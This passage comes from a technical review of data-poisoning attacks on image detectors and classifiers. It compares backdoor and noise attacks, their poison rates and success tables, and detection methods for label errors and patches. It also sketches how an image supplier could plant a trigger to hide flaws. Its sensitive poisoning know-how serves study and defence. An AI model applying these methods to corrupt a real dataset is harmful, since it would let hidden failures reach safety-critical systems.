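Hapuarachchi and colleagues countered the two weaker attacks by converting the images to greyscale. Against the strongest, they also changed the brightness and hue and inverted the colours. Converting to greyscale would not help a steel mill whose cameras already record in grey, because an attacker there has no colour differences to exploit. The group also trained a small network to separate noisy images from clean ones, which it did with more than 99% accuracy. However, they trained it on examples of the same attack, which a real victim would not usually have.

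*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) found that stronger augmentation makes the noise harder for simple networks to learn, and proposed it as a defence. Attackers have since developed noise meant to survive augmentation. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested protective noise against trainers who adapt little or not at all, so it may be less effective than reported against a determined one.

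### When some images stay clean

In most of the severe results so far, the attacker altered every training image. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) notes that earlier attacks of this kind usually need a poison rate of 100%. An attacker who supplies only part of a dataset would struggle to meet that requirement.

Sun and colleagues tested what happens with less. They mixed clean and noisy PASCAL VOC images in different proportions, trained two segmentation models on each mixture, and compared the results with training on the clean images alone. The scores are again mean IoU:

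| Clean share | DeepLabV3, clean images only | DeepLabV3, clean and noisy | DeepLabV1, clean images only | DeepLabV1, clean and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 7.0 | – | 7.0 |
| 20% | 71.5 | 72.4 | 69.0 | 66.6 |
| 40% | 74.4 | 74.5 | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| 60% | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| 80% | 76.1 | 76.1 | 70.5 | 70.4 |
| 100% | 76.2 | – | 70.5 | – |

Both models were useless when every training image had noise. When 80% of the images had noise, DeepLabV3 scored only 3.8 points lower than with fully clean training, and it did about as well as without the noisy images. DeepLabV1 did slightly worse with the noisy images than without them when few clean images remained, so the noise itself could do some harm. Sun's group did not repeat the test on the DINO detector.

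The traffic-sign classifier's accuracy rose even faster as the share of clean images grew. It was about 10% when every image was altered and over 90% when 5% were left clean, which is about 1,570 images, or 36 for each of the 43 kinds of sign.

This abrupt change makes sense because once the model has learned the noise as a shortcut, the noisy images have almost no loss left, so the clean images produce nearly all of the gradient.

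In some cases the noisy images even help. These are results from the pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Noisy share | Clean images only | Clean images plus 2021 noise | Clean images plus the new noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82.97% | 83.41% | 82.94% |
| 50% | 80.02% | 83.04% | 81.11% |
| 90% | 67.57% | 77.28% | 71.88% |
| 100% | – | 61.82% | 14.40% |

Li, Xu and colleagues conclude from this experiment that models gain little from the noisy images. That seems too strong for the older noise, since including the noisy images added almost 10 points when they made up 90% of the data. The new noise ruined the model when every image was noisy, but in any mix with clean images, including the noisy ones lowered the score by at most about half a point compared with discarding them.

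*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) is the one clear exception. It reports that a classifier trained on a clean half of a dataset scored 91.16%, against 69.68% when the training set also included unlearnable images. Losing half of the data can't explain that gap, because both models had the same clean half. If other groups can reproduce the result, poisoning only some of the images could do substantial harm, and the pattern in the other experiments would reflect weaknesses in the particular methods they used.

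### Altering every image of one class

An attacker can also avoid having to corrupt 100% of the images by concentrating on a few classes. *ARMOR* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10 in which only some classes received noise. When two of the ten classes received it, accuracy on those two fell to between 11.5% and 50.8%, depending on the method. When five received it, accuracy on those five fell to between 3.1% and 31.3%. Accuracy on the other classes stayed above 92% throughout.

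A poison rate of 20% can be nearly harmless when the attacker spreads the noise over all of CIFAR-10, but severe when the noise completely covers two of the ten classes. As with label poisoning, the corrupted share of a class matters more here than the overall rate.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on PASCAL VOC, protecting five of its classes. The damage varied a lot by class, with the mean IoU of DeepLabV1 falling from 65.8 to 19.1 for boats but only from 84.4 to 58.6 for birds.

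These results help interpret the steel study's image attack. If the attack altered 60% of the class, for example, 40% stayed clean, and in most of the mixing experiments a clean share of about that size prevented serious harm even from strong noise. The attack might have worked if it had altered the whole class.

### Attacks on one chosen image

Some image attacks need to alter only a few training images because they aim for a single error. The attacker picks one test image in advance and changes those few training images so that the trained model misclassifies it. According to *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), these attacks limit the pixel changes, put no trigger in any image, leave the labels unchanged, and do not reduce the model's general performance.

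Shafahi and colleagues needed one altered image when most of the victim's network stayed fixed, but about 50 to make the attack reliable when the victim retrained the whole network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) reports that altering 1% of the training set gave success rates above 50% against classifiers whose design the attacker did not know. *MetaPoison* (2020) was the first to report success against networks trained from scratch.

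All of these attacks targeted image classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a trigger-free, image-only attack on an object detector, although *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) describes image-only attacks that use a trigger. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that poisoning methods for classifiers carry over directly, because a detector has to find objects and draw boxes around them as well as name them. The attacker would also have to change more outputs. A classifier gives one answer per image, but to hide a particular car from a detector, the attacker would have to lower the score of every candidate location where the detector might report it.

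The lack of published attacks doesn't show that detectors are safe. An attack like this would also go unnoticed in the usual accuracy scores, because one extra error among thousands of test objects barely changes mAP.

### Equal amounts of poison

None of these experiments corrupted the same number of labels and images in the same detector. They do show that the harm from label poisoning and image poisoning grows differently with the amount of poison, so which does more harm depends on that amount. The table shows what to expect when an attacker corrupts part of one class. The renaming column follows from the formulas for systematic label poisoning, and the noise column is extrapolated from segmentation models and classifiers.

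| Corrupted share of the class | Renaming every corrupted object to the same wrong class | Strong optimised noise on the corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Lower confidence, and only the most borderline objects change class | Similar to losing 12% of the images |
| 60% | The wrong class outscores the right one | Similar to losing 60% of the images |
| 100% | The class is lost | The class is mostly lost |

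The effects of the two attacks should differ most when between about half and nearly all of a class's examples are corrupted. In that range, relabeling objects would usually succeed, while adding noise to the images would usually achieve little unless too few clean examples remain to learn from.

Image poisoning did far more harm than random label errors in one comparison, though it also affected a larger share of the data. DINO kept about an eighth of its accuracy with noise on every image, whereas the PASCAL VOC detector trained with 60% of its class labels randomly wrong kept about four fifths.

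The number of poisoned samples also doesn't measure how much access each attack requires. Renaming a class takes a few edits to each label file, but to add UnSeg's noise, the attacker must change the pixels of nearly every image that contains the target class, including any from other suppliers.

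## Backdoor experiments with and without false labels

Most of the experiments so far measured damage by how much accuracy a detector lost on ordinary images. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants to avoid this loss, because the owner will probably test the detector before using it. The relevant score is therefore the attack success rate, the share of test cases containing the trigger in which the detector makes the planned error. Backdoor experiments provide a separate test of how much false labels matter, because they can show whether an attacker needs such labels to teach a detector one specific mistake.

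*ODPure* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from detectors, sorts the mistakes that backdoors are meant to cause into three kinds: giving an object the wrong class, missing an object, and reporting one that isn't there. Attackers have made detectors miss objects and report nonexistent ones while leaving every annotation correct. They have also caused wrong classes and missed objects without altering any images. However, when another group retested several leading attacks in 2026, most were less reliable than the original papers suggested.

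### What the false label contributes

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 cars. An attacker puts a small checkerboard on 200 of them and changes those 200 labels to "person". Only 2% of the car labels are now false, far below the half that theory requires to rename a whole class, but every car with a checkerboard has a false label. The detector can fit the labels only by learning to classify cars with a checkerboard as people.

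If the attacker adds the checkerboards but leaves the labels alone, the detector learns that a car with a checkerboard is still a car. An image-only attacker must put the pattern where the correct annotation already matches the desired output. To hide objects, the attacker can put it on empty road, where the correct target is background. To make the detector report hair dryers that aren't there, the attacker can put it on real hair dryers. In both cases the detector learns a true association, and the error appears only when someone puts the pattern somewhere new.

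The result is harder to predict when the detector has seen the pattern only on empty road, because it has no training examples of a car with the pattern on it. The car's features raise the "car" score and the pattern lowers it. The attack works only if the pattern has the stronger effect.

Image-only attacks on classifiers face a similar difficulty, because the model can learn to predict the correct label from the object alone. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes attackers who first distort images of the target class to make them harder to learn, then add the trigger. The distortion makes the model more likely to rely on the trigger as a shortcut.

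A label-only attacker can choose any wrong output but can't add a pattern to the training images, so the images must already contain the trigger or something that has the same effect on training.

### Changing images and labels together

Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, tested four aims on two detectors. They put a checkerboard patch into some training images and changed the annotations to match, with "person" as the target class. These are the results on COCO, with clean mAP measured at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

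| Aim | Images poisoned | Faster R-CNN, clean mAP | Faster R-CNN, success | YOLOv3, clean mAP | YOLOv3, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a person at the patch | 10% | 38.6 | 95.4% | 54.1 | 95.8% |
| Turn an object with a patch into a person | 30% | 36.1 | 62.8% | 53.4 | 59.4% |
| Turn every object into a person with one patch in the corner | 30% | 35.3 | 47.4% | 52.4 | 48.5% |
| Hide a person with a patch | 20% | 36.9 | 80.0% | 53.9 | 57.4% |

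Chan and colleagues report that the attacks reduced the detectors' accuracy on clean images by less than 10%. Making the detector report a nonexistent person was the easiest of the four aims, probably because the detector only has to recognise the patch. For the other three, the patch must override the features of a real object, and in the third row it must do so from a distance.

False detections of nonexistent people also persisted best through further training. Chan and colleagues further trained detectors poisoned on COCO, using clean PASCAL VOC images. The patch still made the detectors report a nonexistent person more than 92% of the time and miss a real one 51% to 63% of the time, but it made them classify other objects as people in only about 18% of cases. Clean labels for cars and dogs directly contradict the false class, but no clean image shows that a checkerboard on an empty road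 is not a person.

*Natural Occlusion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used objects that block part of a pedestrian, such as a backpack, as the trigger. The attack hid 97.1% of pedestrians on the CityPersons dataset but 75.1% on KITTI. In tests with real backpacks, it failed when the pedestrian turned 90 degrees.

### False sizes as a backdoor

The closest backdoor equivalent to the steel study's attack on flaw size targets driver-assistance systems. Some of these systems estimate a car's distance from the size of its bounding box, so a box that is too small makes the car seem farther away. In *ShrinkBox*, Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) put a patch on some of the cars in KITTI and shrank their annotated boxes by enough to add 5 metres to the estimated distance. If a car's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, a car 20 metres away gets a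 box 80% as tall and 80% as wide. Like the shrunken box in the earlier steel example, this box still counts as correct at the usual IoU threshold.

Shahzad and colleagues trained 60 detectors by training each of six YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models once on clean data and nine times with different amounts of poison. YOLOv9m had an mAP of 65.8 when trained on clean data, and the attack on it reached a success rate of 96% at a poison rate of 4%. The poison rate is the share of the 14,800 car boxes suitable for the attack that were poisoned, so the attacker changed about 590 boxes, or 1.7% of all the training annotations. Larger models learned the backdoor more easily. At a poison rate of 1%, the success rate was 31.3% for the smallest YOLOv10 model and 87.3% for the largest of the three tested. The larger models also kept their accuracy on clean images.

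The 96% may be too high. Shahzad and colleagues counted only predictions that had an IoU of at least 0.6 with the shrunken box. Under the same inverse rule, an unshrunk box around a car less than about 17 metres away would have an IoU below 0.6, so the evaluation would leave the car out instead of counting it as a failed attack.

The distance estimates are better evidence that the attack worked. For cars with a patch, the average error rose from about 1.7 metres to at least 5 metres whenever the success rate was 95% or more. The largest error, 5.5 metres, came from a detector trained with half of the suitable boxes poisoned. For cars without a patch, errors stayed close to normal.

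None of the image-only attacks on detectors described here is designed to change the size of an object's predicted box. Such an attack seems unlikely to work, because correct annotations train the detector to draw a box of the right size whether or not the object has a patch.

### Changing only the images

*Attacking by Aligning* reports attacks that hide and invent objects in exactly the way described above. To hide objects, its researchers scattered five small noise patches over the background of each altered COCO image. To invent hair dryers, they put a patch on every real hair dryer. Clean mAP is the average over ten IoU thresholds:

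| Detector | Clean mAP, no attack | Clean mAP, hiding / inventing | Images altered for hiding | Success, hiding | Success, inventing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 44.3 | 43.6 / 43.4 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 53.9 | 53.6 / 53.4 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.3 | 40.1 / 40.2 | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| DETR (transformer) | 39.9 | 39.1 / 39.3 | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% |

Making the detector report nonexistent hair dryers required changing only 0.16% of the images, or about 190. But these were all the images that contained a hair dryer, so the poison rate within that class was 100%.

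Hiding objects from the two YOLO models took far less poison than the other detectors received. With YOLOv3, altering 5% of the images gave a success rate of 92.6%, and altering 1% gave 43.9%. Optimised noise, by contrast, usually had little effect once a modest share of the images stayed clean. Training on clean images pushes a detector to learn an object's real features, but it can't correct what the detector has learned about a patch that none of those images contains.

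The test for hidden objects favoured the attack somewhat. The researchers used only objects that the detector had found without the patch, and only those at least five times as wide and as tall as the patch. The size restriction did ensure that the patch wasn't hiding the object just by covering it. Unpoisoned detectors stopped detecting between 1.6% and 6.6% of the objects when the patch was added.

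The attack would be hard to find by checking annotations, because they contain no errors. In a steel mill, someone who supplied training images could in principle add a mark to undamaged steel and later use the same mark to hide a flaw. Measuring the detector's accuracy on clean test images would not reveal the attack.

### Changing only the labels

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that many researchers believed a backdoor required poisoned training images. An earlier attack needed none because its trigger was a combination of objects already present in photographs, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker had to wait for that combination to appear and could not add the trigger to an image of their choice.

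The classifier attack in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, called FLIP, removed that restriction. The attacker chooses a trigger, trains a separate model with an ordinary backdoor, and looks for false labels that would push the victim's model in the same direction during training. The trigger never appears in the victim's training set. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, for a small classifier called ResNet-32:

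| Trigger | 300 false labels (0.6%) | 1,000 (2%) | 1,500 (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches in the four corners | 95.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Faint wave over the whole image | 54.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Three altered pixels | 6.0% | 21.2% | 29.9% |

With 1,000 false labels, accuracy on clean images fell from about 92.5% to between 90% and 91%. The number of false labels needed to plant a working backdoor depended heavily on which images were relabelled. It was about ten times as high when the images were chosen at random from the source class, or when they were those that most resembled the trigger. The success rate also depended on the type of model. On another classifier, VGG-19, 1,000 false labels gave the faint wave a success rate of only 48%.

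For detectors, Zhao and colleagues returned to naturally occurring triggers with their CIS-BA attack. The trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead, defined by the relative positions of the two bounding boxes. In the 1.5% of COCO training images that matched, they either changed the person's label to "stop sign" or deleted the person's annotation. Clean mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 hardly changed. For YOLOv3, it went from 68.9 to 68.0 with relabeling and 68.6 with deletion. For YOLOv8, it went from 67.7 to 67.6 with relabeling and 67.8 with deletion.

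Zhao and colleagues measured success on their own videos of people with umbrellas. In six videos with varied lighting, distance and viewing angle, the average success rate was between 98.8% and 99.7%, depending on the detector and the aim of the attack. In three more, in which the umbrella moved around, it was between 95.4% and 98.0%. These rates are less informative than they look, because the six videos total only 98 seconds (5,880 frames at 60 frames per second) and neighbouring frames are almost identical.

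In the same videos, when the umbrella was outside the positions that define the trigger, the planned error occurred in only 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average, so the detectors hadn't simply lost the ability to recognise people near umbrellas. The highest rate was 11%, for YOLOv8 in one video, where many frames were very close to the boundary of the trigger.

The attack also depends on how often the trigger occurs in the victim's data. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack needed a poison rate of at least about 0.9%, or roughly 1,060 COCO images. If the trigger appears in fewer images than that, an attacker who controls only the labels would have to choose a different one, because they can't add images that contain it.

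### Which results are comparable

Researchers tested all three kinds of attacker on YOLOv3 detectors trained on COCO, which makes it tempting to compare the success rates directly:

| Aim | Images and labels | Images only | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent an object | 95.8% | 99.1% | Not tested |
| Hide an object | 57.4% | 93.5% | 95–100% |
| Change an object's class | 59.4% | Not tested | 98–100% |

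The reported results differ largely because the tests differed. The attacker with the most access did worst, but extra access is unlikely to be the reason, since that attacker could always change only the images or only the labels. When measuring how often objects were hidden, Chan and colleagues calculated their success rate over all the people in the test set, including small ones. The researchers who changed only images excluded small objects and those the detector had already missed, and Zhao and colleagues filmed a few people with umbrellas.

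Only the first row allows a reasonable comparison between studies. Both groups put patches into COCO test images and counted how many made the detector report an object of the target class. With Faster R-CNN, the rate was higher with false labels (95.4%) than without (91.9%), but this order did not hold for every detector. Small differences mean little because the target classes, patches and amounts of poison differed, but false labels gave no obvious advantage in making detectors report objects that weren't there.

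The papers use different IoU thresholds, so their clean mAP figures are not comparable. The relevant figure in each case is the change from the same detector without the attack. FLIP's results are for a classifier, so they are weak evidence of how many false labels a detector would need.

### Retesting the attacks on the same detectors

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, provide a much better comparison. They retested several attacks with the same detectors, the same blue square as the trigger and the same definition of success. One was an attack by Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, which hides objects of any class by adding a patch and shrinking the annotated box to zero. Dunnett's group also tried deleting the record completely, and varying the patch size in the image-only attack. These are the success rates for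 hiding objects in COCO:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, zero-size boxes | Images and labels | 28.7% | 44.4% | 97.9% |
| Same attack, records deleted | Images and labels | 35.1% | 39.7% | 97.4% |
| *Attacking by Aligning*, one patch size | Images only | 33.4% | 38.2% | 32.2% |
| Same attack, varied patch sizes | Images only | 55.2% | 61.9% | 79.9% |
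| *BadDet+* | Images, labels and training program | 97.0% | 98.5% | 97.6% |

When patch sizes varied, the image-only attack hid more objects than either false-label attack on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but fewer on DINO. False labels therefore don't always make a backdoor stronger. However, the attacks used different poisoning rates, because Dunnett and colleagues generally kept those from the original papers. The original image-only attack on Faster R-CNN had altered every training image.

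The attack by Luo and colleagues looked stronger in the original paper because they measured it by mAP. With 5% of the data poisoned, Faster R-CNN's clean mAP fell only from 37.4 to 36.9, but its mAP on images full of patches was 10.6, compared with 35.2 for a normal detector. In the retest, mAP on such images was even lower (3.8), yet fewer than half the objects had disappeared. Many of the rest had duplicate or badly placed boxes, which lower mAP without hiding the objects.

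An attack's success rate can also overstate its effect, because a detector can report the same object twice, once with the false class and once with the correct one. When Dunnett's group retested the *BadDet* attack that changes an object's class, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on all three COCO detectors. But the correct detection was still there for 76% of the objects with FCOS, 45% with Faster R-CNN and 58% with DINO. A car might still brake for a pedestrian if its detector reported both a pedestrian and a stop sign in the same place.

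Adding more poison did not reliably solve either problem. On a dataset of traffic signs, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced duplicate correct detections when the poison rate for changing classes was 100%. That rate alters only one object in every suitable image, so many objects in the training set remained clean. For the attacks that use false labels to hide objects, higher rates helped modestly but substantially reduced clean accuracy. Liezenga and colleagues also needed a lot of poisoned data to plant a backdoor in their detector of military vehicles.

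Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is unreliable for hiding objects and works for changing classes only on some detectors. Hiding did work well in some cases. On traffic signs with the trigger in a fixed position, deleting records hid 94% of the signs from DINO but only 4% from Faster R-CNN, and DINO's clean mAP fell by 3 points. Under the class-changing attack, YOLOv5 still detected 3% of signs correctly, DINO 6%, and Faster R-CNN 86%.

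Target assignment probably explains much of this variation. Faster R-CNN and FCOS train several predictions for each object, so the attack must suppress the correct class in all of them. DINO matches each object to a single prediction, which concentrates the effect of the false label. YOLOv5 also trains several predictions per object, but its class loss strongly penalises even a moderate score for the original class.

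Hiding an object is harder for a related reason. Deleting a record turns a few candidates into background, but nearly all the candidates in an image are background already. Dunnett and colleagues argue that the poisoned candidates therefore have little influence on training. This could also help explain why the steel study's abstract gives no result for missed flaws.

Their own attack avoids the problem by adding a loss term that penalises any confident, correct detection of an object with the trigger. It succeeded more than 96% of the time on all three COCO detectors, both at hiding objects and at changing their class. When changing classes, it left correct detections for at most 3.2% of the objects. So the detectors could learn a strong backdoor, but training on poisoned data didn't always produce one. However, the attack requires control of the training program, which a dishonest annotator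 or image supplier normally doesn't have.

Dunnett and colleagues did not retest CIS-BA, the only one of these detector attacks that leaves every image unchanged. Zhao's group tested it only on YOLO models, and Dunnett and colleagues found that some other attacks worked much better on YOLOv5 than on Faster R-CNN. A fair test of label-only backdoors would include more types of detector and measure how often the detectors still report the person correctly alongside the false stop sign.

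## Label errors in real datasets and the search for poisoned data

Researchers planted the errors in nearly all of these experiments, but honest annotators also make many. In four standard detection datasets, unlabeled objects and inaccurate boxes are common, while wrong class labels are rare. Correcting the training labels raised detectors' AP by less than 2 points on two of the three datasets tested. Software can find many false labels by comparing them with a detector's predictions. This fails when the errors are so consistent that the detector has learned them, as it would in a successful label attack.

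### Errors in four standard datasets

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate images from COCO, PASCAL VOC, KITTI and Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. For most images, three people in turn marked every object of a class, two drew or checked the boxes, and at least 11 voted on each object's class.

The table gives the errors in the original annotations as a percentage of their total number. "Clear" objects are at least 40 pixels tall and have a class probability of at least 80% based on the votes.

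| Dataset | Missing, all / clear | Inaccurate box, all / clear | Wrong class, all / clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% / 3.6% | 3.8% / 2.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| PASCAL VOC | 11.6% / 2.4% | 7.0% / 4.1% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% / 7.3% | 21.0% / 9.5% | 0.7% / 0.3% |
| KITTI | 57.4% / 2.4% | 18.1% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 1.2% |

Penquitt's group concludes that missing annotations are the main source of error in every dataset. That holds when all objects are counted, but among clear objects, inaccurate boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. Many of KITTI's omissions were deliberate. Its makers marked some regions "don't care" to show that they had left objects there unlabelled.

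The COCO figure depends heavily on what counts as an object, because someone who counts every face in a distant crowd will find many more missing annotations than someone looking for obvious mistakes. The 16,219 missing annotations come from 5,000 images, which is more than three per image and would mean that the original annotations missed about 31% of objects. But when experts checked a sample of 600 images for the same study, they found that the original annotations missed 13.1% of visible objects. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) estimated that only 5% of COCO images had any overlooked objects.

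In an earlier project, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) examined KITTI's pedestrians more closely, checking 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian annotations. Outside the "don't care" regions, they found 228 missing pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall and 156 badly placed boxes. With other limits on size and certainty, the number of missing pedestrians ranged from 42 to 683.

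### Retraining on corrected labels

Correcting a dataset's labels can change a detector's score in two ways. Better training labels may improve the detector, and better test labels may change the score even if the detector is unchanged. In the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues trained three detectors on both the original and the corrected labels and tested them on both, so the two effects can be compared. All changes below are in AP points, averaged over the ten IoU thresholds.

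| Dataset and detector | Correct only the test labels | Correct the training labels, test on corrected labels | Correct the training labels, test on original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN | −5.6 | +0.3 | −2.7 |
| PASCAL VOC, RT-DETR | −6.1 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| PASCAL VOC, YOLOv8 | −7.0 | +0.9 | −2.2 |
| Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN | +5.1 | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| Cityscapes, RT-DETR | +4.3 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
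| Cityscapes, YOLOv8 | +6.3 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | −38.6 | +28.6 | −36.3 |
| KITTI, RT-DETR | −51.2 | +34.1 | −44.0 |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | −48.0 | +27.5 | −43.4 |

On PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, correcting the test labels changed the scores by 4 to 7 points, while correcting the training labels raised them by at most 1.8. Correcting only the training labels lowered the score on the original test labels in four of the six cases.

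Even the small gains may not all reflect better detection. The same procedure produced the corrected training and test labels, so a detector trained on the corrected labels may partly be learning the new annotators' habits. Penquitt's group notes that an independent test would need a third set of annotations or another task.

KITTI is the exception, and it resembles a systematic attack more closely than the other two. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored 78.5 on the original test labels and 27.3 on the corrected ones. Small objects in "don't care" regions can't explain the whole drop, because its score for large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that the researchers did not train on KITTI, scored higher on large objects with the corrected labels, rising from 36.2 to 67.5. The detectors trained on KITTI had apparently learned its particular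 way of labelling, which raised their scores on the original test labels.

Careless correction can make a dataset worse. In the 2025 pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people a single question about each box, whether it contained a pedestrian. This took about 38 seconds of combined work per box but introduced several hundred new errors, more than it removed. The process they trusted most took about 125 seconds per box and used 48 answers on average.

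### Finding false labels through disagreement

Checking every label this carefully is expensive, so developers need a way to decide which to check first. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) uses the training loss to do this. Its method, loss inspection, runs a trained two-stage detector on each image, compares the predictions with the annotations, and adds up the class and box losses from both stages for each box. A person then reviews the boxes with the highest totals.

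Missing records and wrong classes produce a high class loss, and misplaced boxes produce a high box loss. To catch invented records, the method adds every annotated box to the list of candidates, even where the detector finds no object.

Schubert and colleagues tested it on clear daytime images from BDD100K, corrupting 5% of the annotations with each of four kinds of error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen non-error, so 50% is no better than guessing. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The second figure in each pair comes from a detector trained on labels with the same rate of errors.

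| Error | AUROC, original / faulty training labels | Best F1, original / faulty training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 99.7% / 99.6% | 74.5 / 60.3 |
| Invented record | 98.5% / 90.6% | 75.0 / 18.0 |
| Deleted record | 94.9% / 91.7% | 41.8 / 37.9 |
| Moved or resized box | 65.5% / 57.2% | 16.8 / 12.7 |

Inaccurate boxes were by far the hardest to find, even though the simulated errors were large, each reducing the IoU with the original box to between 0.4 and 0.7. An attacker who wanted a detector to underestimate the size of flaws could make much smaller changes.

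To find real errors, the group reviewed the 200 boxes with the highest losses in each of several datasets:

| Dataset | Wrong class | Invented record | Missing record | Inaccurate box | Boxes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 26 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15.5% |
| KITTI | 4 | 75 | 0 | 17 | 47.5% |
| COCO | 18 | 14 | 1 | 17 | 24.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | 10 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 11.5% |

Many of the invented records in KITTI were probably labels for objects hidden for a few frames behind something, such as a bus. The search found almost no missing records until the researchers limited it to predictions that overlapped no annotation. It then found 125 in COCO and 175 in PASCAL VOC, and 61.0% and 71.5% of the reviewed boxes, respectively, contained an error. This restriction helps only if the reviewer already suspects that records are missing.

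ObjectLab scores whole images instead. It splits the dataset into five parts and judges each part with a detector trained on the other four, so that no detector judges an image it has already seen. The score combines three signs of trouble:

- The detector is more than 95% confident about an object that has no matching annotation.
- It is more than 95% confident that an annotated object belongs to a different class.
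- Its predicted box for an object differs from the annotated box of the same class.

Tkachenko and colleagues found real errors in 71 of the 100 most suspicious COCO images when they used their stronger detector, and in 57 when they used Faster R-CNN. They don't break these hit rates down by type of error. ObjectLab also has no score for invented records, because its developers found none in the datasets they examined, and an attacker could exploit that gap.

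Loss inspection and ObjectLab both did worse in the 2026 study, which had a far more complete list of real errors. On COCO, loss inspection found 31% of the errors, and 14% of its flags were correct. ObjectLab found 28%, with 35% of its flags correct. Sorting the detector's unmatched predictions by confidence found 51%, with 38% correct. This simple method also had the best F1 on the other three datasets. The comparison is somewhat unfair to loss inspection, which needed a different detector from the others.

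All these methods also depend on the detector noticing the object. In the 2025 study, 330 pedestrians that met the size and certainty limits were missing from the original labels or had inaccurate boxes. One detector's predictions covered 260 of them, and another's covered only 186. Under looser limits, up to 66% of the errors were not found.

### When the detector has learned the error

Schubert and colleagues prove that false class labels have a higher loss than true ones if the detector has learned the data well and the errors are random, not too frequent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. A systematic attack does not spread its errors evenly, and it may also prevent the detector from learning the data well.

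Suppose an attacker renames a share r of "severe" flaws as "minor", and the detector's scores settle at the shares of the two labels, as theory predicts. For the same kind of flaw, a true label then has a loss of −ln(1 − r) and a false one has a loss of −ln(r):

| Share renamed | Loss of a true label | Loss of a false label |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.13 | 2.12 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 72% | 1.27 | 0.33 |

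At a poisoning rate of 12%, the false labels stand out by their loss. At 50%, the loss doesn't distinguish false labels from true ones, which fits the poor results of Chadwick and Newman's filter at that rate. At 72%, the reviewer would see the true labels first, and anyone who trusted the detector might mistake them for errors and change them to match the attack.

A backdoor can cause the same problem at a much lower poison rate, because once a detector has learned the trigger, its loss on the false labels is low.

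False boxes are also hard to find. Tkachenko and colleagues noticed that predicted boxes tend to be accurate except in classes where poorly annotated boxes confuse the detector. If an attacker shrinks every box in a class, the detector learns to predict shrunken boxes, which match the annotations. ObjectLab's five-way split doesn't help, because all five parts contain the same error.

One way around this is to use a detector that was not trained on the suspect labels. The 2026 study used Grounding DINO for every method except loss inspection. That works for cars and dogs, but a general-purpose detector is unlikely to grade flaws in steel the way a particular mill does. The mill would need labels from trusted inspectors, kept out of the attacker's reach.

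### Finding patches in images

An altered image with a correct label may cause no disagreement at all, so a search for image poisoning has to examine the pixels. Liezenga and colleagues built AutoDetect to find patches in military training data. They first tried a backdoor attack on their own set of 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They put a patch in some of the images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". These are the results for YOLOv10, with ranges covering nine patch sizes:

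| Images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | – |
| 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0% |
| 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4% |
| 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5% |

The attack worked reasonably well only at poisoning rates that also obviously damaged the detector. In many cases, the detector misclassified clean images as trucks at least as often as images with the patch. Liezenga's group therefore suspects that the false labels caused the harm and the patch contributed little. With so many false labels, the experiment was closer to ordinary label poisoning than to a working backdoor.

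AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder was trained on COCO photographs, so it reconstructs ordinary scenes fairly well and unusual patterns badly. AutoDetect averages the reconstruction error over every 25 × 25 pixel window of a 320 × 320 image and takes the highest average. It flags the image if that value is unusually high compared with those from a set of clean images. For the military data, 99 clean images were enough.

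With a colourful patch of 25 × 25 pixels, AutoDetect's AUROC was 94.1% on the military images, 96.5% on COCO and 97.0% on PASCAL VOC. Of the rival methods that the group ran itself, the best scored 90.2%, 63.7% and 72.5% on the same datasets. AutoDetect classified 95% of the PASCAL VOC images correctly.

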